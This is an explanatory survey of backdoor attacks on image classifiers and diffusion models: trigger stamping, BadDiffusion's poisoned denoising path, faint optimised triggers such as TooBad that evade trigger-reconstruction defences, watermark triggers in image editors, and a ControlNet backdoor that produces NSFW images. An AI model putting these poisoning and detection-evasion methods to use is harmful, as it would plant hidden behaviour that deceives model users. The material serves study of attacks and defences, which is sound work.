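# Salient image regions and conditional diffusion models in backdoor attacks and defences

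## Backdoors, diffusion models and saliency maps

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model or its training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The model then produces the output the attacker wants, called the target. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Since about 2022 they have also studied attacks on diffusion models, a family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion. Defenders also use diffusion models to remove triggers from suspect images. *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (May, Tatro and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such defence for image classifiers, "salient conditional diffusion", whose name is easy to mistake for that of an attack.

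### Stamping a trigger on an image

Suppose a classifier is being trained to sort photographs into ten classes. An attacker with access to the training data pastes a small white square into the corner of some photographs and relabels those photographs "frog". The classifier learns to recognise ships and trucks as usual, but it also learns to associate the square with "frog". Its owner tests it on ordinary photographs and finds nothing wrong. But if anyone adds the square to a photograph of a truck, the classifier labels it "frog".

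Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced this attack as a threat to people who pay someone else to train a model and people who download a trained one. Their simplest test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is always dark in the original images, so the trigger could not appear by accident. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one chosen as the attacker's label. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoored classifier failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images.

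A second experiment used a detector of US traffic signs and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. With each trigger, the backdoored detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Retraining a backdoored US detector to recognise Swedish signs did not fully remove the effect. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, whereas the same trigger lowered the accuracy of a detector trained without a backdoor by only 2.5 percentage points.

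May and colleagues write the stamping of a trigger $r$ onto an image $x$ as

$$x \oplus r = (1-m)\odot\big((1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,p(x)\big)+m\odot x .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the pattern, which may depend on the image, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ is 1 where the image is unchanged and 0 where the trigger goes. In their main experiments the trigger is a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image, so $m$ is 0 on nine of the 1,024 pixels. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern covers the image beneath it. The literature calls $\alpha$ the transparency, although in this formula a larger $\alpha$ makes the pattern more opaque. In the experiments in *TrojanZoo* (2020), a test suite for backdoor attacks, a larger $\alpha$ means a more transparent pattern. Those experiments found that attacks tend to be much more sensitive to the trigger's transparency than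 to its size. However, none of the attacks worked with a partly transparent trigger of a single pixel on ImageNet photographs.

The attacker has two aims, and one optimisation problem holds both:

$$\min_{r\in R,\;\theta}\;\mathcal L(x\oplus r,\,t)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(x,\,y).$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far the network with weights $\theta$ is from giving the stated label. The first term is small when the network classifies triggered images as the target $t$, and the second is small when it gives clean images their true label $y$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $R$ is the set of triggers the attacker is willing to use. The attacker needs the second term because, in Gu and colleagues' threat model, the user rejects any model whose accuracy on held-out images falls below a set level.

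Attacks differ in which parts of this problem they optimise. BadNets fixes the trigger and trains only the weights. TrojanNN, a later attack, also adjusts the trigger's pixel values until they strongly activate chosen neurons. WaNet replaces the patch with a warp of the whole image that is too slight for a person to see.

They also differ in labelling. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates dirty-label attacks, where the attacker changes the label of each altered image to the target, from clean-label attacks, where every altered image keeps its correct label, so a person checking the dataset sees no mismatch. The poison rate is the number of altered examples divided by the size of the training set. A rate of 10% was enough in the digit experiments.

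Two numbers summarise most results on classifiers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model $f$ maps to the target:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr_{x}\big[f(x\oplus r)=t\big].$$

The clean accuracy reduction (CAR) is the drop in accuracy on untampered images, in percentage points, caused by a defence. A defender wants both CAR and the attack success rate (ASR) to be low, and CAR can be negative if the defence improves the classifier. In many experiments, ASR is above zero even without a backdoor. If the test set contains ten equally common classes and includes images of the target class, a perfect classifier with no backdoor has an ASR of 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to that class. An ASR of 11% on such a test therefore means that the attack has failed almost completely.

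### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image is left. To learn this it needs examples of images at every stage of ruin, and those are easy to make. The forward process takes a clean image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise over $T$ steps. In the notation of Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, each step is

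$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal N\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big).$$

Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, a small number that the designer fixes in advance. Sums of Gaussian noise are themselves Gaussian, so the steps collapse into one. Writing $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to step $t$ (no relation to the trigger's $\alpha$),

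$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Training draws an image, a step $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$, computes $x_t$ from this formula, and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta$ so that it recovers the noise from the noisy image:

$$L=\mathbb E_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

The reverse process uses that estimate to step backwards. From pure noise $x_T$, it repeats

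$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}+\sigma_t z,\qquad c_t=\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, $c_t$ sets how much of it to subtract, and $z$ is fresh noise of a small scale $\sigma_t$, which the last step leaves out. The loss constrains the network only on the kinds of noisy image that occur in training. An attacker who controls training can therefore teach it something quite different for inputs outside that range, at little cost to its ordinary output.

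Most large image generators run this procedure on compressed images rather than pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an encoder that compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that restores them, then run the diffusion on the grid. Stable Diffusion works this way, turning a 512×512 image into a 64×64 grid. The equations stay the same, with the compressed image $z_t$ in place of $x_t$. More recently, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, treat flow matching, which learns a deterministic path from noise to data, as a growing alternative to diffusion, and describe a shift from the older U-Nets to transformers.

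### Four ways to steer the output

Without conditioning, a diffusion model generates a random image of the kind it was trained on. Conditioning is any extra input that steers the output, and each kind gives an attacker a different place to put a trigger.

Text is the most familiar. In Rombach and colleagues' design, an encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors, and the denoising network consults that list through cross-attention:

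$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

The queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. Each location in the image receives a weighted mixture of information from the prompt, with the most weight on the words that match it best. Training is as before, except that the network now estimates the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and $\tau_\theta(y)$.

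Using a starting image is simpler. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) takes a rough picture, such as a few coloured brushstrokes, adds noise up to an intermediate time $t_0$ and runs the reverse process from there. On a scale where $t_0=0$ returns the brushstrokes unchanged and $t_0=1$ ignores them, values between 0.3 and 0.6 gave good results for reasonable sketches. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the sketch. The same operation applied to a suspect photograph is called purification, a defence that aims to remove the trigger by adding noise and then denoising. There is a similar trade-off here, since too little noise leaves the trigger intact and too much destroys the content of the photograph.

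With a mask, the model fills in one part of an image and leaves the rest alone, a task known as inpainting. Lugmayr and colleagues do this with an ordinary diffusion model by overwriting the known pixels at every step:

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot k+(1-m)\odot u .$$

The known part $k$ is the original image with the right amount of noise for that step, and the unknown part $u$ comes from the network. As in the trigger formula, $m$ is 1 on the pixels that stay. A single pass tends to match texture but not meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a hole in a picture of a dog was filled with fur. The method therefore adds noise back and repeats the step so that the new content can adjust to its surroundings. The benefit levels off at about ten repeats.

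A control map is an image that dictates layout, such as an outline drawing, a depth map or a stick figure showing a pose. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built ControlNet, an add-on network that lets Stable Diffusion follow such maps. They freeze the original network, copy its encoding half and its middle block, and train only the copy. For a frozen block $\mathcal F$ with weights $\Theta$, a copy with weights $\Theta_c$ and a control map that a small network has encoded as $c$, the combined output is

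$$y_c=\mathcal F(x;\Theta)+\mathcal Z\big(\mathcal F(x+\mathcal Z(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big).$$

Each $\mathcal Z$ is a "zero convolution", a layer whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero when training starts, and the system behaves exactly like the original model. The copy then abruptly learns to use the map, usually within 10,000 steps. During training, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the text prompts with empty ones, which pushes the copy to read content directly from the map.

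The main security difference between conditioning methods is whether they add trained components. A text encoder and a ControlNet both have their own weights, which can carry a backdoor even if the main model is clean. SDEdit and RePaint add no weights, so a backdoor that responds to the starting image or the mask has to be in the diffusion network itself. This difference matters less for inpainting models that are trained to take an image as a direct input.

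Success is also harder to define for a generator than for a classifier, because the output is an image rather than a label. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a study of backdoors that diffusion models inherit through merging, counts a triggered output as a success if its mean squared error from the target image is below 0.05. This test works only if the attacker wants one exact image, not any image of a certain object or in a certain style. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, distinguishes five types of target for diffusion models, compared with one in work on classifiers. It sets metrics for each type and adds a common evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o judges the images. Attack success rates from papers with different targets are therefore not directly comparable.

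The usual measure of whether a backdoored generator still works normally is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image classifier, Inception, turns a set of generated images and a set of real ones into feature vectors. A Gaussian distribution fitted to each set has a mean ($\mu$ for generated, $\mu_w$ for real) and a covariance ($C$ and $C_w$), and the distance between the two is

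$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu-\mu_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot be used to judge a single image, and papers such as *DiffSafeMerge* compute it on outputs made without the trigger. Attackers therefore also want a low FID, so a low score does not show that a model is safe.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it influences a model's output. The pixels with the highest scores form the salient region. Work on backdoors often uses two methods to compute these maps, and they require very different levels of access to the model.

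Grad-CAM needs the model's internals. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the picture some feature occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the score $y^c$ for a class $c$ and compute how much it would change with each cell of each grid. Averaging over the $Z$ cells of a grid gives that grid a weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the grids with negative values set to zero:

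$$w_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big).$$

This is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper), so a small trigger may cover less than one cell.

RISE needs only the model's outputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of the image and watch what happens to the classifier's confidence. They draw a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount, multiply the image by it and record the probability $f$ that the classifier gives to the class in question. After $N$ such masks $M_i$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

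$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb E[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

A pixel scores highly if the classifier tends to be confident when that pixel is visible. In one of their examples, a classifier wrongly identified a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map linked the mistake to the one black sheep. The method requires a lot of computation. May and colleagues used 2,000 masks, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which compares RISE with Grad-CAM and other methods, used 4,000. A defender who can only query a model cannot reduce the computation by switching to Grad-CAM, which needs access to the model's gradients.

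Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested how well saliency maps find triggers by planting the triggers themselves, so they knew what the maps should highlight. They trained 36 backdoored models with triggers of different colours, shapes, textures, positions and sizes, and ran seven saliency methods on them. Six failed to highlight the whole trigger. The only method that could uncover all of it does not use the model's internals, which is mildly encouraging for black-box defences. Defences that rely on saliency maps are also vulnerable to attacks on the maps themselves. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained networks whose predictions stay largely accurate but whose saliency maps change when a trigger is present, either to a pattern the attacker chose or so that the pixels that really matter lose their high scores.

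### Influential and conspicuous

"Salient" also has an everyday meaning, something that catches the eye, and writing on backdoors can mix the two senses. It helps to use "salient" for pixels that influence the model and "conspicuous" for what a person notices. Petsiuk and colleagues give the standard reason for separating them. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, while a person asked to mark the important part of the picture would mark the cow.

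A yellow sticker on a traffic sign is easy for anyone to see, but how much it influences a model depends on the model. Gu and colleagues showed the same stickered signs to an honestly trained detector and a backdoored one, in an experiment where the attacker's goal was to cause any wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on stickered signs for the honestly trained detector, and from 86.4% to 1.3% for the backdoored one.

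WaNet's slight warp is the opposite case, since it controls the classifier but a person looking at the picture sees nothing odd. The same is true of a BadNets variant that May and colleagues tested, in which a faint pattern covers the entire image. The technical sense of "salient" can miss triggers like these. Any working trigger influences the backdoored model, but saliency maps score pixels one at a time, so a trigger that spreads its influence over the whole image may leave no small region that stands out. The classic patch is both conspicuous and salient, and in May and colleagues' experiments the RISE map of a patched image responded most strongly on the patch. Defences that look for a compact salient region work best against this kind of trigger.

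### Where the ideas meet

Diffusion models play three roles in this subject. In one, the diffusion model is the victim, and the trigger is in its input. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces such backdoors to poisoned training data and to ready-made models from third parties. The trigger may be in the noise from which generation starts, as in BadDiffusion, an early attack by Chou, Chen and Ho, or in any of the four kinds of conditioning. Saliency methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE do not apply directly here, because they explain a single number, such as the probability of a class, and a generated picture does not come with one. A defender would first have to choose what to measure.

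In other attacks, the attacker uses a diffusion model as a tool against another model, often a classifier. Inpainting and image editing can put a natural-looking object into a chosen part of a training photograph, where a pasted square would be easy to notice. Abbasi and colleagues note that earlier clean-label attacks, which need altered images that still fit their labels, already used generative synthesis. A saliency map can also help the attacker by showing which region of a photograph a classifier relies on.

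In the remaining role, the diffusion model is a defence. May and colleagues call their method "salient conditional diffusion" (Sancdifi). They use RISE to find the pixels that most influence a suspect classifier, then purify the image with a diffusion model, applying the strongest noise to those pixels. "Salient" means influential on the classifier, and "conditional" refers to the mask they build from the saliency maps. The backdoor is in the classifier, not in the diffusion model, which was trained on clean images.

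## Triggers in the noise and in the input image

While a backdoored classifier only has to output one wrong label when its input contains the trigger, a backdoored diffusion model has to generate the attacker's image through the same long series of denoising steps it uses for ordinary images. The attacker must therefore train it to follow a second path through those steps when the trigger is present. The trigger can be in the random noise from which generation starts, or in an image that someone gives the model to repair or edit. The first attacks, in 2022 and 2023, used obvious triggers such as a stop sign or a pair of glasses, but later attacks use triggers too faint to see.

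### A second denoising path

Many diffusion models train on unlabelled images, so the attacker has no labels to change, and adding pictures of stop signs to the training set would only teach the model to draw a stop sign occasionally. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, therefore changed the training procedure as well as the data. Their attack, BadDiffusion, assumes that the victim downloads a ready-made model, measures the FID of its ordinary output and accepts the model if the score is as good as the publisher promised.

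For the poisoned examples, BadDiffusion replaces the usual forward process with

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,s+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $y$ is the target image and $s$ is a training photograph with the trigger stamped on it. At the first step, $x'_t$ is almost entirely the target. As $t$ grows, the target fades out, the stamped photograph fades in, and noise builds up over both. By the last step almost nothing of the target remains, and the noise is centred on the stamped photograph instead of on zero. The reverse of this process leads from noise that carries the trigger to the target. The photograph under the trigger changes from example to example, so the trigger is the only constant cue. To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise and runs the usual sampling procedure.

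The network also needs a different goal on this path. At each step the sampler must remove a little of the stamped photograph as well as some noise. The attacker leaves the sampler alone, so the network's noise estimate has to include this extra part. If the attacker poisons a share $p$ of the training examples, the average loss is

$$L=(1-p)\,\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2+p\,\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon+\kappa_t s-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\big\|^2,\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\big)\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\beta_t}.$$

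The first term keeps the ordinary output good, and the second trains the path to the target. The poison rate $p$ sets the balance between them, as $\lambda$ does in the attack on a classifier. Because $\beta_t$ is small, $\kappa_t$ is close to half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The correction is therefore tiny when the image is almost clean and approaches half of the stamped photograph when the noise is heavy. The two terms conflict less if the network can easily tell $x_t$ from $x'_t$, so the attacker has a reason to choose a trigger that shifts the noise a long way.

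### Glasses, stop signs and grey boxes

Chou and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned a public model with one of two 14×14-pixel triggers, a grey box or a stop sign. They measured success by the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the target. For one target, a picture of a hat, the MSE was 0.241 before poisoning. With the grey box, it fell to 0.158 at a poison rate of 5%, 0.007 at 10% and 0.00001 at 20%.

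They conclude that 5% is enough in most settings, but the fine-tuned model seems to have often missed the target at that rate, with an average error of 0.158. Training from scratch at 5% worked, with an error of 0.000003, but it produced worse ordinary images (an FID of 18.0, against 8.5 after fine-tuning).

The fine-tuned models had a better FID than the original download, which scored 14.8. The extra training could explain this, but the paper's check is unclear because it reports an FID of about 28.6 for a model with the same amount of extra training on clean data, yet describes this as better than the original. On CelebA-HQ, a set of 256×256 photographs of faces, the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a cat. At a poison rate of 20%, the error fell to 0.003 and FID improved slightly, from 8.4 to 7.4.

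Chou and colleagues also tested the trigger in damaged images. They had a model trained with the stop-sign trigger at a 10% poison rate restore 2,048 images with added noise, missing lines or a missing box. The model repaired images without the stop sign and produced the target when the stop sign was present. They scored the repairs with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, and did not report an ASR.

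This test is closer to a practical attack than tests that start from pure noise. Software normally draws the starting noise at random, so only someone who controls that step can use a noise trigger, whereas anyone who can upload a picture can use a trigger in a damaged photograph. However, the model in this test has no separate input for a photograph, so the trigger still enters through the image that denoising starts from.

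*TrojDiff* (2023), by Weixin Chen, Dawn Song and Bo Li, also trains a separate denoising process for triggered inputs. They tested three kinds of target and two types of trigger on two diffusion models and two datasets, and reported strong attacks with little loss of quality on ordinary inputs. One trigger was a whole picture of Hello Kitty. With one of the two samplers they used, the attacker must also modify the sampling code, so the victim has to run that code as well as the attacker's model.

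BadDiffusion does not change the sampler, but it works poorly with many faster samplers. Its correction $\kappa_t$ depends on the sampler adding fresh noise at every step, while samplers such as DDIM and DPM-Solver can follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image. In one stop-sign test at a 10% poison rate, the error was 0.009 with the original sampler and 0.128 with DDIM, not far below the 0.148 for a model without a backdoor.

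Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, traced the failure to the correction the network has to learn, which is twice as large when the sampler adds no fresh noise. Their loss includes a setting for the type of sampler and gives each training example its own clean and poisoned weights. It has BadDiffusion as a special case and also covers latent diffusion models and score-based models, a related family that keeps the image at full strength while the noise grows.

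A poison rate of about 10% was enough for VillanDiffusion's attack to work on CIFAR-10. With the hat as the target, FID stayed better than the clean model's at poison rates below 70%. The attack was harder on the faces, where it worked at a 20% poison rate but raised FID by 25% to 85%. Chou and colleagues believe longer training would reduce this increase. They also introduced the MSE threshold that later papers use to calculate ASR.

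BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion report different results for a simple defence, which clips pixel values to their normal range at every denoising step. In the BadDiffusion experiments, clipping could disable the backdoor. For the grey box and the hat at 20% poisoning, it raised the error from 0.00001 to 0.109 and left FID almost unchanged. In the VillanDiffusion experiments, clipping damaged the ordinary images from most of the faster samplers, and the backdoor usually survived.

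### Faint triggers in the noise

Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, stopped choosing the trigger by hand. They train a trigger generator $g$ alongside the diffusion model:

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta,g^*)\quad\text{where}\quad g^*=\arg\min_g\big\|S\big(\epsilon_\theta,\,P+g(P)\big)-y\big\|^2,\qquad \|g(P)\|_\infty\le C .$$

$P$ is the input, either noise or a photograph, and $S$ is the whole sampling process. The inner problem is to find the trigger that brings the current model's output closest to the target $y$ without changing any value in the input by more than $C$. The outer problem is then to train the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, much as before. Because solving the inner problem requires running the sampler and computing gradients through it, Li and colleagues cut sampling to three to ten steps. Even so, training from scratch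 on a single graphics card took about three days for CIFAR-10 and twelve days for the faces.

On CIFAR-10, a single trigger for all noise samples gave an MSE of 0.003 at a 5% poison rate, with an FID of 11.8 against 12.8 for a clean model. On CelebA-HQ, a 30% poison rate gave an MSE of 0.005 and an FID of 11.2, against 12.4 for a clean model. The results for these tests don't include ASR.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger from attacks on classifiers called a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most images it is added to. Han and colleagues train a generator to produce the pattern, using an image classifier to check that it works, and then plant it as a trigger with VillanDiffusion's training method. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value was 0.04, compared with 0.47 for earlier triggers.

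Han and colleagues report an ASR of 100% at a 5% poison rate, against 56% for VillanDiffusion with a visible trigger. In a test with a shoe as the target, FID was 20.3 without poisoning, 19.1 at 5% poisoning and 38.0 at 90%. The attack was much weaker on score-based models, where ASR was 12% at a 50% poison rate and reached 82% only when the poison rate was 98%.

The UIBDiffusion trigger comes from a classifier, so nothing in its design ties it to the attacker's target. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, instead search for the trigger on a clean diffusion model before they plant any backdoor. They minimise

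$$\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big\|\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon-M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,t)\Big\|^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger and $M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,t)$ is the partly denoised image that the clean model makes from triggered noise by step $t$. The other terms give the target with the amount of noise that belongs to that step. A good trigger therefore already pushes the clean model towards the target, and the poisoning has less left to teach. Truong and Le limit the size of each change and allow the trigger to alter only a fifth of the values in the noise. On CIFAR-10 the search takes about five minutes, compared with roughly two hours for the fine-tuning that follows.

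They then compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same hat target. Their ASRs were:

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion (visible stop sign) | UIBDiffusion (faint) | TooBad (faint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

TooBad also had the lowest FID of the three across the poison rates in the test of ordinary images. At 10% poisoning, however, VillanDiffusion's triggered images had a slightly higher structural similarity to the target (0.99 against 0.96). On faces, with a latent diffusion model and 5% poisoning, TooBad reached 98%, VillanDiffusion 32% and UIBDiffusion 19%.

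The 16% for UIBDiffusion is far below the 100% that Han and colleagues report at the same poison rate, although both teams attacked CIFAR-10 models with a hat target and 50 epochs of fine-tuning. For score-based models at a 50% poison rate, however, Truong and Le measured 65% for UIBDiffusion, while Han and colleagues found only 12%. Differences in implementation or in the success threshold may explain these discrepancies. Until the cause is known, comparing attacks within one paper is safer than comparing them across papers. TooBad has a large lead at low poison rates, but that result depends on its inventors' own runs of the rival methods.

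### Faint triggers in a photograph

An editing or inpainting model that takes a photograph as a separate input gives the attacker an easier place for a trigger. The starting noise can stay ordinary, because the photograph itself can tell the model which path to follow. Li and colleagues attacked a model that receives a photograph with a hole in it, a mask that marks the hole, and a text instruction. For a poisoned example the loss is

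$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,\,t,\,\tilde x+\delta,\,m,\,c)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $y_t$ is the target image with ordinary noise, $\tilde x$ is the photograph with the hole, $m$ is the mask and $c$ is the text. The shifted forward process and the correction $\kappa_t$ have both disappeared. The network simply learns to denoise towards the target whenever the photograph contains the trigger. Attacks that poison ControlNet's training data also use an image input, in their case the control map.

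The trigger has to avoid the hole, where all pixels should be zero and any change would be easy to detect. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the trigger to the visible part of the photograph and use the generator to adapt it to each picture and mask. They fine-tuned the model for only five epochs on about 10,000 images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. With changes of at most 0.04, the average error from the target was 0.007, regardless of the text instruction. FID on untriggered images was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the clean model, and LPIPS did not change. As in their noise tests, they give no ASR.

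Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, made the trigger with existing deep watermarking models, which hide a short message in a photograph, usually so that its owner can prove where it came from. They hid a fixed 100-bit message in some training photographs and taught InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures from written instructions, to output a fixed target whenever the message was present. An image owner could use the same method to stop others from editing a picture with a model trained this way.

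With the usual denoising loss alone, ASR was only 62% for the watermarking model StegaStamp and 34% for RoSteALS. Chen and colleagues added a second loss that compares the decoded picture directly with the intended one. At a 10% poison rate, this raised ASR to 95.6% for StegaStamp and 89.4% for RoSteALS. A third watermarking model, VINE, reached only 55.2%, and its backdoor also produced the target for 11.4% of photographs without a watermark. The other two models had false activation rates of at most 0.3%.

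Editing quality also dropped most with VINE. CLIP, a model that compares images and text, can measure how closely an edited picture resembles the original. On this measure, the clean editor scored 0.82, and the backdoored editors scored 0.76 with StegaStamp, 0.75 with RoSteALS and 0.69 with VINE. The StegaStamp and RoSteALS editors matched the clean editor on a measure of how well the edit follows the instruction.

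VINE makes the faintest watermark of the three, which suggests that fainter triggers are weaker. More specifically, Chen and colleagues attribute a trigger's strength to how far the watermark moves the compressed version of the photograph that the editor works on. StegaStamp moved it furthest and had the highest ASR, even though RoSteALS changed the pixels more by two standard measures of image quality. But LPIPS, which is meant to track what people notice, ranks the three watermarks in the same order as their ASR, so visibility could also explain the results. Three watermarks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

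The watermark triggers survive some ordinary changes to a photograph but not others. StegaStamp's ASR was 93% with part of the image missing and 85% after JPEG compression, but it fell to about 20% after blurring or cropping and to 2% after rotation. Someone who straightens or crops a photograph before editing it could disable the trigger by accident.

### What invisibility costs

The papers on early attacks did not compare visible triggers with faint ones, so they did not show that a trigger had to be visible. In the closest test, Chou and colleagues varied the size of BadDiffusion's triggers. When they shrank the grey box from 18×18 pixels to 4×4, the error between the output and the target hat image rose from 0.013 to 0.233, almost the value for a model without a backdoor. With the stop sign, it rose from 0.098 to 0.166. The figures for the 14×14 triggers are close to those from the 5%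 poison rate, at which the attack only partly worked, so the test suggests that a large patch helps when poisoned examples are scarce. It provides little evidence about attacks with more poisoned examples.

Li and colleagues give more direct evidence. They relaxed the limit on each change from 0.1, which they consider invisible, to 0.4. The error from the hat was highest at the 0.1 limit, at 0.0023, but it did not fall steadily as the limit rose, and was 0.0001 at 0.2 and 0.0011 at 0.3. FID stayed between 12.3 and 13.0, close to the clean model's 12.8. The attack therefore succeeded without a visible trigger, and hiding the trigger did not clearly reduce the quality of ordinary images.

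A hidden trigger needs careful design. When Han and colleagues used a universal perturbation from the original method instead of their own generator, ASR fell from 100% to 44%. They attribute this to how little the original pattern shifts the noise. When they raised the strength of their own trigger from 0.05 to 0.1, the attack needed fewer training epochs and reached 100% ASR at a 2% poison rate, although some of the target images were poor. A stop sign produces a large shift without any search, while a faint trigger needs optimisation, more poisoned examples or longer training. TooBad's results suggest that a good search can more than make up for the faintness.

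For triggers in the noise, this effort mainly helps the attack evade detection software, since few people look at the noise. Defences such as Elijah and TERD try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Truong and Le tested these two and a third, PureDiffusion, against TooBad, and none detected it. When they removed the limit on the size of each change, detection accuracy rose to 28% for Elijah, 85% for TERD and 100% for PureDiffusion. When they kept that limit but let the trigger alter every value in the noise, accuracy was between 13% and 20%.

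## A trigger in the control map

A ControlNet comes as a separate file, so an attacker can put a backdoor in it and leave Stable Diffusion untouched. Lapid and Dubin (2025) did this in *Losing Control*, using a company logo as the trigger. If the logo is in the corner of the source photograph, the system generates an image the attacker chose, regardless of the user's prompt. In their experiments, this was an NSFW ("not safe for work") image. Without the logo, the system is supposed to work normally.

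Lapid and Dubin describe two ways for the backdoor to reach a victim. In their formal threat model, the attacker adds poisoned examples to someone else's training data but has no other role in training. Elsewhere they assume that people download trained ControlNets from sites such as Hugging Face, which hosted over 1,100 versions at the time and did little to check uploads. The experiments fit the second route better, because training stopped as soon as the attack succeeded on all 50 validation images, and only someone who knows the trigger can test for that. The poisoned examples would also be fairly easy to find in a shared dataset, since they all contain the same explicit image.

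### From a logo to a finished picture

Suppose someone has a portrait and wants a new picture with the same composition. An edge detector turns the portrait into a line drawing of the face, hair and shoulders. This drawing is the control map, and the prompt describes everything else about the new picture.

To poison the training set, the attacker takes a few photographs and stamps the logo $L$ on each one. If $P$ is the stamping and $T$ is the edge detector, a training pair changes as follows:

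$$\big(x,\;T(x)\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\big(x_{\text{target}},\;T(P(x,L))\big).$$

The left-hand pair trains the network to draw a photograph from its outlines, and the right-hand pair trains it to draw the target from any outlines that include the logo. The trigger must therefore still be visible after edge detection, and a logo is because its sharp borders become lines in the map. The loss is the ordinary denoising loss, as in the attack on inpainting.

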